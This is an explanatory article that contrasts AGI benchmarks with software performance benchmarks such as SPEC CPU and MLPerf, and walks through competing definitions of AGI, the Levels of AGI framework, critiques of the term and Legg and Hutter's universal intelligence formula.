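# Benchmarks for Artificial General Intelligence and How They Differ from Software Performance Benchmarks

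## What an ordinary performance benchmark measures

In computing, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for running them and a formula for scoring the results. Engineers use benchmarks to compare machines, such as by measuring which processor finishes a job sooner or which server answers more requests per second. AI researchers use the same word for tests of what an AI system can do. Some of those tests aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence, though definitions differ.

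A performance benchmark runs known tasks and reports how fast or how cheaply a machine does them correctly. An AGI benchmark tests whether a system can do, or learn to do, tasks that nobody prepared it for. Researchers disagree about which tasks those should be, which humans to compare the system with, and what score would be high enough. Performance benchmarks are much less contested and have most of the same components, so it is easier to see in them what each component does.

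The word "benchmark" comes from surveying, where a bench mark is a known point from which a surveyor measures other locations. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that hardware and software vendors, universities and researchers have run since 1988, publishes a list of what a useful computer benchmark needs. The benchmark needs a workload, which is a strictly defined set of operations, and at least one metric, usually a time or an amount of work per unit of time. It also needs running rules, which state what hardware, software and tuning a tester may use, and a check that the machine did the work and produced meaningful output. Most benchmarks also have a reference point, a known machine or result that gives the raw number a scale.

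A speed measurement means very little unless the benchmark also checks that the program's answers are correct. SPEC relays an anonymous engineer's offer to make any program arbitrarily fast if the answers don't have to be right. Its other examples come from real mistakes. In one, a benchmark runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, may skip work that has no effect on the output, so a compiler that removes the loop looks a billion times faster than one that keeps it. In another, a program hits an error halfway through and stops. If nobody compares its output with the expected answer, it appears to have finished in half the time.

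### SPEC CPU 2026

SPEC's current test of processor-heavy computing, SPEC CPU 2026, consists of 52 programs, most of them from real applications. They include the Python interpreter, a C compiler with 3.8 million lines of code, a chess engine, an ocean model and a simulation of neutrons moving through a nuclear reactor. SPEC provides the source code, and the tester supplies the computer and the compiler. The score therefore measures the hardware and software together, as SPEC intends.

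The programs form four suites. Two contain mainly whole-number ("integer") work and two mainly calculation with decimals ("floating point"), and each kind has a SPECspeed and a SPECrate version. SPECspeed measures latency, the time one task takes, and SPECrate measures throughput, the work completed per unit of time. A motorbike courier has lower latency than a freight train but much lower throughput.

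SPECspeed runs one copy of each program and measures how long it takes. The tester may split that one job across many processor cores. The result for each program is a ratio:

SPECspeed ratio = time on the reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine

SPEC's own example is a program that plays the board game Othello. The reference machine needed 37,556 seconds for it and a tested system needed 2,956.313 seconds, so the ratio is 12.70. SPECrate instead runs several independent copies at once, as many as the tester likes, and counts them all:

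SPECrate ratio = number of copies × time on the reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine

The SPECrate version of the Othello program has a smaller workload, and the reference machine ran one copy of it in 638 seconds. A tested system ran four copies at once in 294.95 seconds, for a score of 4 × 638 ÷ 294.95 = 8.65. In both versions a higher score is better, and there is no maximum score.

Besides its programs, a SPEC benchmark consists largely of rules for running them. SPEC forbids testers to modify the source code except under very restricted circumstances. Each program's output must match an expected output, typically within a stated tolerance because different machines round numbers differently. Testers run everything three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower result. On one example system from 2019, a full run of a single suite took about 5 to 9.5 hours.

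SPEC has specific rules for compilers, because compilers offer many optimization settings and a patient engineer can find the best ones for each program. For a "base" result, the tester compiles the programs in a suite with one common set of optimizations. For a "peak" result, which is optional, the tester may tune each program separately. The base result is closer to what an ordinary user would get, and the gap between the two shows how much the extra tuning improved performance. SPEC also bans optimizations that work only on its own test programs, a kind of gaming that has close parallels in AI testing.

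SPEC assumes that testers are honest and relies on disclosure instead of employing an independent auditor for these tests. A published result must describe every condition that affects performance, and the components must be products that customers can obtain, so that anyone who doubts the result can rebuild the system and get nearly the same number.

### Why SPEC uses the geometric mean

Each suite yields a dozen or more ratios, but buyers want one number. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the ratios divided by how many there are, gives a misleading summary, as a small example shows.

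Suppose machine A takes 10 seconds on one program and 40 seconds on another, while machine B takes 20 seconds on each. We can compute the ratios first with B as the reference machine, then with A.

| Reference | Machine scored | Program 1 | Program 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 20/10 = 2 | 20/40 = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
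| A | B | 10/20 = 0.5 | 40/20 = 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

By the arithmetic mean, A is 25% better when B is the reference, and B is 25% better when A is the reference. The choice of reference therefore determines which machine wins, even though neither machine's times have changed.

The geometric mean multiplies the ratios, then takes the square root for two programs, the cube root for three, and so on. Here it is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 in both cases, so the machines tie. To see why, let the reference times be r₁ and r₂, machine A's times a₁ and a₂, and machine B's times b₁ and b₂. Then A scores √(r₁r₂ ÷ a₁a₂) and B scores √(r₁r₂ ÷ b₁b₂). Dividing A's score by B's cancels the reference times and leaves √(b₁b₂ ÷ a₁a₂), which is √(400 ÷ 400) = 1 with the numbers above.

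The same cancellation works for any number of programs. SPEC's reference machine is a Lenovo server with a processor from 2019, but SPEC points out that choosing a different machine would not change the relative standing of any two systems.

The geometric mean is not the right summary for every buyer. Machine A needs 50 seconds to run both programs in sequence and machine B needs 40, so someone who runs exactly that pair every day should buy B, even though the machines tie on the geometric mean. The geometric mean gives equal credit for halving the time of any program, long or short. That is a choice about what to value, and it suits people who do not know in advance which programs they will run most. SPEC recommends that buyers test their own applications if they can, and does not claim that a standard benchmark can replace this.

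### MLPerf Inference

SPEC CPU times general software. The main industry benchmark for AI models is MLPerf, from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with more than 125 member organizations. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system can perform inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. Results come out in rounds. David Kanter, the head of MLPerf, announced the first round of 2026, v6.0, at the start of April. In *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, Kanter (2026) counted a record 24 participating organizations. Round v6.1 followed in September.

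MLCommons supplies a load generator, a program that sends requests to the system in a prescribed pattern and measures the responses. This is a simple example of a harness, the software around a model during a test. In a speed test, the harness does little more than send requests and time the responses. In a test of an AI agent, a model that acts over many steps, the harness also gives the model observations and tools, stores its memory and passes on its actions, and can greatly affect the result.

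The pattern of requests depends on the scenario, and MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* sets out the main ones:

- In the offline scenario, the load generator sends everything at the start and the score is plain throughput. This resembles a company that processes a pile of documents overnight, with nobody waiting for any particular one.
- In the server scenario, requests arrive at random moments, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution: they come independently of one another at a steady average rate, so they sometimes bunch together. The score is the highest throughput the system can sustain while still meeting a latency limit.

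For some language models there is also an interactive scenario, which has the same kind of random arrivals and tighter limits.

The latency limits are necessary because there is a tradeoff between throughput and latency. A chip that runs language models works most efficiently when it processes requests in large batches, which raises the total output per second but makes each user wait longer. Without a latency limit, a system could achieve high throughput while responding too slowly for any customer to accept.

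MLCommons sets most of these limits at the 99th percentile (P99), the time within which the system answers 99% of requests. An average can hide slow responses. If 98 requests out of 100 take one second each and the other two take thirty, the average is under 1.6 seconds, but the P99 latency is thirty seconds. The Endpoints edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives another reason, which is that latency rises steeply as a system nears full load, where a vendor seeking high throughput wants to run it.

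A language model produces its answer in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one, so a single latency figure is not enough, and MLPerf uses two. Time to first token is the wait before any answer appears, and time per output token is how long each later token takes. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, notes that time to first token includes the trip across the network when measured on the user's side but leaves out the external network when measured on the server's side.

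For round v6.0, MLCommons (2026) published these limits for two openly available models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Scenario | P99 time to first token | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Server | 3 seconds | 80 milliseconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Interactive | 2 seconds | 15 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2 seconds | 80 milliseconds |
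| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | 1.5 seconds | 15 milliseconds |

The speed test for GPT-OSS-120B has the model summarize medical articles in answers averaging 1,250 tokens. An answer of that length can take up to about 103 seconds under the server limits and about 21 seconds under the interactive limits. Submitters engineer their systems to meet these limits. Red Hat, a software company that entered GPT-OSS-120B, had to cut its time to first token from 3.4 seconds to 2.1 to meet the three-second limit.

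The limits can greatly reduce throughput. In v6.0 the chip maker NVIDIA reported about 2.5 million tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 offline, 1.6 million in the server scenario and 250,000 in the interactive one. These figures come from several entries that may not have used the same machine, so they do not isolate the effect of the limits, but the drop is in the expected direction.

### The accuracy gate

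Unlike the parts of MLPerf described so far, the accuracy gate checks the quality of the model's answers. Its design is the most useful part of MLPerf for understanding AGI benchmarks.

The gate exists because there are easy ways to make a model faster and worse. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and storing each with fewer digits makes the arithmetic quicker while introducing small errors. A submitter who pushed this far enough would have a very fast system that talked nonsense. MLCommons therefore requires a minimum quality. For DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons set the bar in the "closed" division at 99% of the accuracy of a reference version, which itself stores numbers in a compact eight-bit format. (In the closed division everyone must use the same model as the reference. An "open" division allows other models and retraining.)

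The hard questions used for this accuracy gate come from five public sets, including the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students; GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. DeepSeek-R1 writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. The reasoning tokens count toward the speed score, but only the final answer counts for accuracy.

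For GPT-OSS-120B, MLCommons used different tasks to test speed and accuracy, which was new for MLPerf Inference. The model has to reach 82.92% on the AIME problems, 74.95% on GPQA-Diamond and 84.68% on LiveCodeBench at high reasoning effort. The timed run then uses the medical summaries at low effort. Because the tests are separate, a submitter could use an accurate system for the accuracy test and a less accurate one for the timed run, so MLCommons added two checks. One repeats the GPQA questions with the system configured as it is for the timed run. The other requires the average length of the timed answers to stay within 10% of the reference, which keeps the amount of work comparable.

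MLCommons has similar rules about shortcuts. Its interactive DeepSeek-R1 scenario allows speculative decoding, in which a small add-on predicts the next few tokens and the full model checks them. The more predictions the model accepts, the faster it runs. MLCommons prescribes which add-on to use and forbids training it further, so nobody can inflate the acceptance rate.

The speed figures therefore have quite a precise meaning, and they can improve without any model getting smarter. According to *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a report on the September round by the Hungarian hardware news site HardverFokusz.hu, a cluster of 512 AMD chips led both the offline and server scenarios of the test using DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025. The report also says that better software alone had made NVIDIA's systems up to 1.6 times faster since v6.0. Kanter noted in April that the most popular test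 still used Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that is no longer considered advanced. The model's age hardly matters for a speed test, because an old model is still a good workload for a new machine.

### When success becomes the score

MLCommons has since carried the same design over to AI agents. MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons (2026) introduced in March, tests any system that a client can reach through a web address, and plots throughput against the speed each user experiences instead of reporting a single figure. Its v1.0 results came out in November. They use recorded coding sessions and office workflows in which the model calls on tools over many turns. NVIDIA (2026) compared two of its systems running the model Kimi K3, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens per second. The newer Vera Rubin system produced about 410 tokens per second for each kilowatt of power, and the older GB300 about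 37. (The Vera Rubin result is provisional, as MLCommons had not yet verified it.)

MLPerf Endpoints also checks quality using SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects that a model has to fix. AI companies used SWE-bench Verified for years as a headline measure of their models' capabilities. In MLPerf Endpoints, it confirms that faster serving has not reduced the model's quality, and the reported result is tokens per second.

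A performance benchmark and a test of ability can use the same questions but measure different things. Under MLPerf's rules, a system must reach a minimum accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, and systems that do so are compared only on speed, even if one barely meets the minimum and another easily exceeds it. A test of ability instead scores the percentage of questions answered correctly. An AGI benchmark also requires the tasks to be unfamiliar to the system, and the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond's questions does not alone guarantee that.

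A benchmark that scores success on unfamiliar tasks also has to differ from a performance benchmark in other ways. SPEC can give every tester the full source code of its 52 programs because the computer still has to run them. Special tuning can still raise a score, so SPEC bans it. A system that has already seen the answers to an AGI benchmark can repeat them, and its score is then little evidence of how it would handle something new. Designers therefore often keep tasks secret from the people who build and train the systems, since a task loses some of its value once it is published.

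AGI benchmarks also differ from SPEC CPU in their reference point. SPEC CPU scores each machine against a reference machine chosen for convenience, and because it combines the results with a geometric mean, that choice does not affect how any two machines compare. An AGI benchmark usually uses human performance as the reference, and the choice of people matters because the benchmark is meant to show how the system compares with them. A score that passes when the reference group is passers-by could fail when it is experts.

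Readers of SPEC and MLCommons results want to know which of two machines is faster, or whether one is fast enough for a particular purpose. They can tell from a ratio or a token count, so neither organization has to define when a computer is fast or supply a general theory of speed. A second is the same unit whatever program is run, and a buyer whose needs differ from the benchmark's programs can test others. General intelligence has no comparable unit. To read a percentage of solved tasks as evidence of AGI, one first needs an account of what general intelligence is and a reason to think that these tasks require it.

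## What the definitions of AGI ask a test to measure

Researchers have proposed several definitions of general intelligence, and each would lead a tester to measure something different. Some of the disagreement goes back to the term's origins.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper warning that new technologies could set off an arms race. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. These are two different standards, because a machine might plan a supply route as well as an officer without matching a brain's complexity.

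Most AI researchers got the term from a different source, a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 their provisional title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither Legg nor Goertzel knew of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's description of AGI, which includes learning to solve problems that the systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Current AGI benchmarks are designed to test something close to this.

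The term AGI caught on as a protest against the field's narrow focus. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov. Some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. She said the goal then shrank. Robots kept struggling to fold laundry and turn doorknobs, so common definitions dropped the physical world, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

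Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that many people now use "AGI" to mean a machine smarter than any human. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that this confuses generality with level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow task, while the first large language models were general but not very good.

The word "general" is itself a problem. Goertzel concedes that no real system will be totally general, though some are more general than others. He liked that the word recalls the "g factor", which psychologists proposed to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But some psychologists doubt that a single ability like this exists. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that abilities can even conflict, since young children learn fast and flexibly but, for related reasons, plan badly.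 If Gopnik is right, a single score for general intelligence combines abilities that should be measured separately.

### Four things a test could observe

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviewed nine well-known definitions of AGI and related ideas. Many such definitions are vague about which tasks and which people they mean. It helps benchmark builders to sort the definitions by what a tester would have to observe, which gives roughly four groups.

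A tester could measure reward by placing a system in many environments, such as games or simulated worlds, each of which awards points for doing well, and adding up the points. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote the best-known formula for this, which covers every environment a computer could in principle generate. The formula doesn't include a list of human skills, and a system could earn its points in ways very unlike a person's.

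Others would measure how efficiently a system learns. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan defined AGI in 2015 as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, similarly defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. On this view, a system's existing skills are weak evidence of intelligence, because its developers may have trained it on exactly those skills. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet, and should learn better than people do after reading far less.

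The third group starts from human psychology. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which suggests testing the abilities behind those tasks one by one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) does this with adapted versions of tests that psychologists give people, and sets the standard at the level of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory and social cognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of these ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

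Finally, a tester could measure how well an AI does paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers an even more demanding version, in which employers would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job. Unlike the other definitions, these allow performance to be measured in money. Morris and colleagues point out that this measure is incomplete, because some things we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price.

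### One system, four verdicts

These four definitions are nearly equivalent when applied to people, because we expect human abilities to come together. We expect a good accountant, for example, to remember last week and to pick up a new card game in an evening. An AI system may have some of these abilities without the others, so it could meet one definition and fail another.

A hypothetical system does office work, such as drafting contracts and checking budgets, better than 95 out of 100 professionals. But by each Monday, it has forgotten everything it learned the week before. It also needs 500 moves to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, while a person needs 50.

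Under the reward definition, how the system compares with a person depends on which environments the tester picks. Suppose a game gives one point for every move after the player has worked out the rules, which takes the person 50 moves and the system 500. If the game lasts 10,000 moves, the person scores 9,950 points and the system 9,500, about 95% as many. If it lasts 600 moves, the person scores 550 and the system 100, about 18% as many. The system's weekly forgetting doesn't lower its score in either game, provided the game is over by Monday. A test of this kind could also include office work, but Legg and Hutter's formula gives most weight to simple environments, so expertise in contract law would add little to the score. The definition also sets no score at which a system counts as AGI.

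The system does much worse under the efficiency definition. It fails because it needs ten times as many moves as the person, however long the game lasts. Its office skills do not change this result, because they may only reflect what its developers put into training.

The system also fails when we test mental abilities one by one, because its long-term memory is worse than almost anyone's. Its reasoning may be excellent, but Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant cognitive weakness. Teaching the system to learn new games quickly would fix its problem under the efficiency definition, but not its memory.

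The system might pass under OpenAI's definition. It is most likely to pass if the test consists of self-contained office assignments, assuming most valuable work happens at a computer. But if the tester gives it a job for three months, someone has to brief it again every Monday, and an employer may well prefer a human. The system could keep written notes, but then we would have to decide whether the notes are part of the system. The same definition can therefore lead to different results, depending on how the tester turns it into tasks.

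Changing the definition of AGI can also reverse the ranking of two systems, which changing SPEC's reference machine cannot do. A system that learns quickly but knows no accounting would rank above the office system under a definition based on learning efficiency, and below it under one based on the work a system can do.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research organization, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had specified a definition or a test. Critics applied their own standards. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can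 do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation, compared the claim with OpenAI's own charter and found it flawed. Astra looked strong on learning efficiency. The AGI Society cites a finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games. Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI arrived years ago with the first language models.

These people partly disagree about what Astra can do, but they are also applying different definitions. In *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why the choice of definition matters more than it used to. AI has progressed very unevenly. If it had moved smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which you can easily point to from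 far away but which is not much use as a landmark once you are inside it.

### The Levels of AGI framework

Morris and colleagues tried to make the concept more useful by replacing the yes-or-no question with a grid. Their nine definitions led them to six principles for any definition of AGI:

- Judge what a system can do, and ignore the process by which it does it. A system need not think like a human or be conscious. This rules out, for example, the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a computer that really has a mind, since nobody has an agreed method of detecting one.
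- Measure generality and performance together. A model that attempts everything and often gets it wrong has only the first.
- Require cognitive and "metacognitive" tasks but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
- Count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it. Laws or ethical concerns may keep a capable system out of a job.
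- Use tasks that resemble things people value in real life ("ecological validity"), even when they are harder to score automatically.
- Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The grid has one scale for performance and another for generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples show how Morris and colleagues rated systems in 2023.

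| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks for Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
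| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, a system must do at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English, which is a higher standard than the median adult worldwide. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so their general rating was Emerging.

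Several of the older definitions fit in the grid. Agüera y Arcas's claim that language models are already AGI fits level 1. Legg's and Shanahan's definitions fit level 2 best, and OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore be referring to different levels.

A separate scale for autonomy describes how people and the system share the work. At level 0, a person does everything. From level 1 to level 5, the AI is successively a tool, a consultant that acts when asked, a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that leads with human guidance, and a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels feasible, but people can still choose a lower one. A driving examiner, for example, would have good reason to use an ordinary car even if perfect self-driving cars were on sale. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, requires high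 autonomy, so a very capable system whose owners allowed it little autonomy would not qualify as AGI.

Morris and colleagues described a benchmark to go with the grid but did not build it. It would cover a broad range of abilities, from mathematical reasoning to social intelligence, and include open-ended tasks that people may have to judge by hand. It would be a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. Testers would try to show that a system falls short of a level by looking for tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do well enough. They could accept the system as general once its remaining failures were too unusual to matter in practice.

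This leaves undecided which tasks a test should include and what share of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues decline to name a figure, but they expect the share to be very high, though probably not 100%, because individual people's abilities are also uneven and we still call them intelligent. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory at certain levels.

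The office system's rating depends heavily on these choices. It could rate as Expert AGI if most of the tasks resemble office work, but it might not get past Emerging if learning new skills quickly is compulsory. The grid can record a verdict precisely, but the tester has to settle most of the original dispute before filling it in.

The principles can also conflict. DALL-E 2, an image generator, made pictures good enough for an Expert rating, but most users could not write the prompts needed to get them, so in practice it might only have been Competent. Testing it with a skilled prompter would show what the system *could* do but would make the test less realistic.

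### Whether AGI is worth measuring at all

Some researchers think better definitions are the wrong solution. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) identifies six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, and most of them are relevant to measurement.

The simplest trap in using the term AGI is the illusion of consensus, in which people seem to share a goal because they use the same word. A related trap is bad science, because if nobody defines "intelligence" in advance, almost any good result can pass as evidence of it and no result can count against it. "Generality" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a system does many different tasks, that someone could train it for any task, that it copes with tasks absent from its training or that it handles many kinds of data. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight such meanings and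 complain that most papers never choose between them.

They also object to definitions that look neutral but contain value judgments. Calling an ability part of intelligence partly means saying that it is worth having, and they think the mathematics of the reward-based definition obscures this judgment. OpenAI's economic definition makes its values visible, but they doubt that economic value should come first. They use the term "goal lottery" for the adoption of goals through luck or commercial incentives, without adequate justification. *The Myth of AGI*, by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025), argues more bluntly that the definitions mainly suit the financial arrangements of the people who offer them.

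The last trap is exclusion. Only a few large companies can afford to build the leading systems, so they have the most say in what the goal is, while experts in other fields and people affected by AI have little. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose replacing the single goal with many specific ones and involving more people in choosing them.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody needed a benchmark to know whether the bomb had worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as obvious, because no particular level of capability stands out, or its effects to be as immediate, because technologies take decades to spread through an economy.

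One critique sorts definitions of AGI into three groups and finds a fatal flaw in each. Definitions based on a system's impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world rather than the system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, which we shouldn't, so no laboratory test can settle it. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because we can't easily observe them. Definitions based on behavior lead to benchmarks, and developers then build systems that beat the benchmarks without necessarily being useful.

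Morris and colleagues' principle of counting potential partly answers the first of these objections, because a tester can ask whether a system could do a researcher's job if we allowed it to. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no simulation is realistic enough to tell us. That seems too strong as a general claim, since a simulation may be a poor test of running a clinical trial but quite a good test of checking a budget. Even if their forecast of slow economic change is correct, it is no reason to stop measuring. They themselves want early warning systems for AI that can improve itself, and those systems would depend on measurement.

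The best reply to both critiques is that a rough target, stated openly, is better than none. Burnell and colleagues call their list of faculties a starting point, not the definitive account of cognition. Readers who think the list omits a faculty can name it, and those who care only about memory can look at the memory score. Without a published target, companies would still claim to have reached AGI, and it would be harder to show they were wrong.

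Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede part of this reply. They credit the Levels of AGI framework with separating disagreements that other definitions blur together, and they can't rule out that someone will avoid the traps while keeping AGI as a goal. Their main worry is the term itself, which they argue has so much cultural weight that careful definitions will not stop people from projecting utopias and catastrophes onto it.

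The events of September 2026 give them some support. The Levels of AGI framework had been public for almost three years, and Brockman and Huang made their claims about Astra without using it or any other definition. But this is a better argument against the label than against the tests, because it is useful to know that a system needs ten times as many moves as a person to learn a new game, whether or not anyone calls the system AGI.

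## Scoring an agent over every possible environment

The reward-based measure of intelligence is the most general, covering every environment that a computer could generate. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from about 70 informal definitions of intelligence. They thought the phrase "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" captured most of them, and they defined each part of it mathematically.

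An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, based on everything that has happened so far.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

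The agent in the formula isn't told its goal and has to find out what earns reward. Psychologists who test animals use food in the same way, since they can't explain a task to a rat. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1, because otherwise an endless game could give an infinite amount.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it.

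Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. We mark 58 as wrong only because the rule behind it is much more complicated. The formula gives simple environments more weight, so it favors agents that expect simple patterns.

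A toy version with just three environments shows how the sum works.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.625, and agent B scores 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.25. Both agents get 1 in one environment, 0.5 in another and 0 in the third, but A scores higher overall because it got its 1 in the simplest environment, which has a weight of 1/2.

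Legg and Hutter argue that the full formula ranks familiar agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly. Deep Blue also does badly, because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation beats Deep Blue, because it learns at least some of the pattern in almost every environment. An agent that plans two moves ahead does better still. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a tiny reward or climb up for none, but sliding down on the next turn brings a far larger reward than resting. An agent that looks only one move ahead mostly stays at the bottom.

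AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it exactly.

The formula ignores how much computing an agent uses. Legg and Hutter point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They also don't object to an agent getting its answers from an impossibly large lookup table. Learning quickly from little data raises an agent's score, but only through the extra reward it brings.

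### A reference machine that can change the winner

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Defining complexity therefore requires choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, as the reference machine. This is much like choosing a programming language. A language with a built-in command for chessboards would make chess a very simple environment.

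Suppose another reference machine reverses the complexities in the toy example, so that environment 1 takes 3 bits and environment 3 takes 1 bit. A now scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B scores 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.625. B now ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

SPEC's choice of reference machine cannot change how two computers rank, because the reference times cancel out in the ratio of their scores. In the universal intelligence formula, the reference machine sets the weights inside a sum, which do not cancel, so a different choice can change how two agents rank.

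A theorem shows that switching universal machines changes a complexity by at most the length of the translator program that lets one machine run the other's programs. A few bits hardly matter for very complex objects, but complexity is an exponent in the formula, so even a small change can greatly alter an environment's weight. If each machine needs a 10-bit translator to run the other's programs, the weight can change by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

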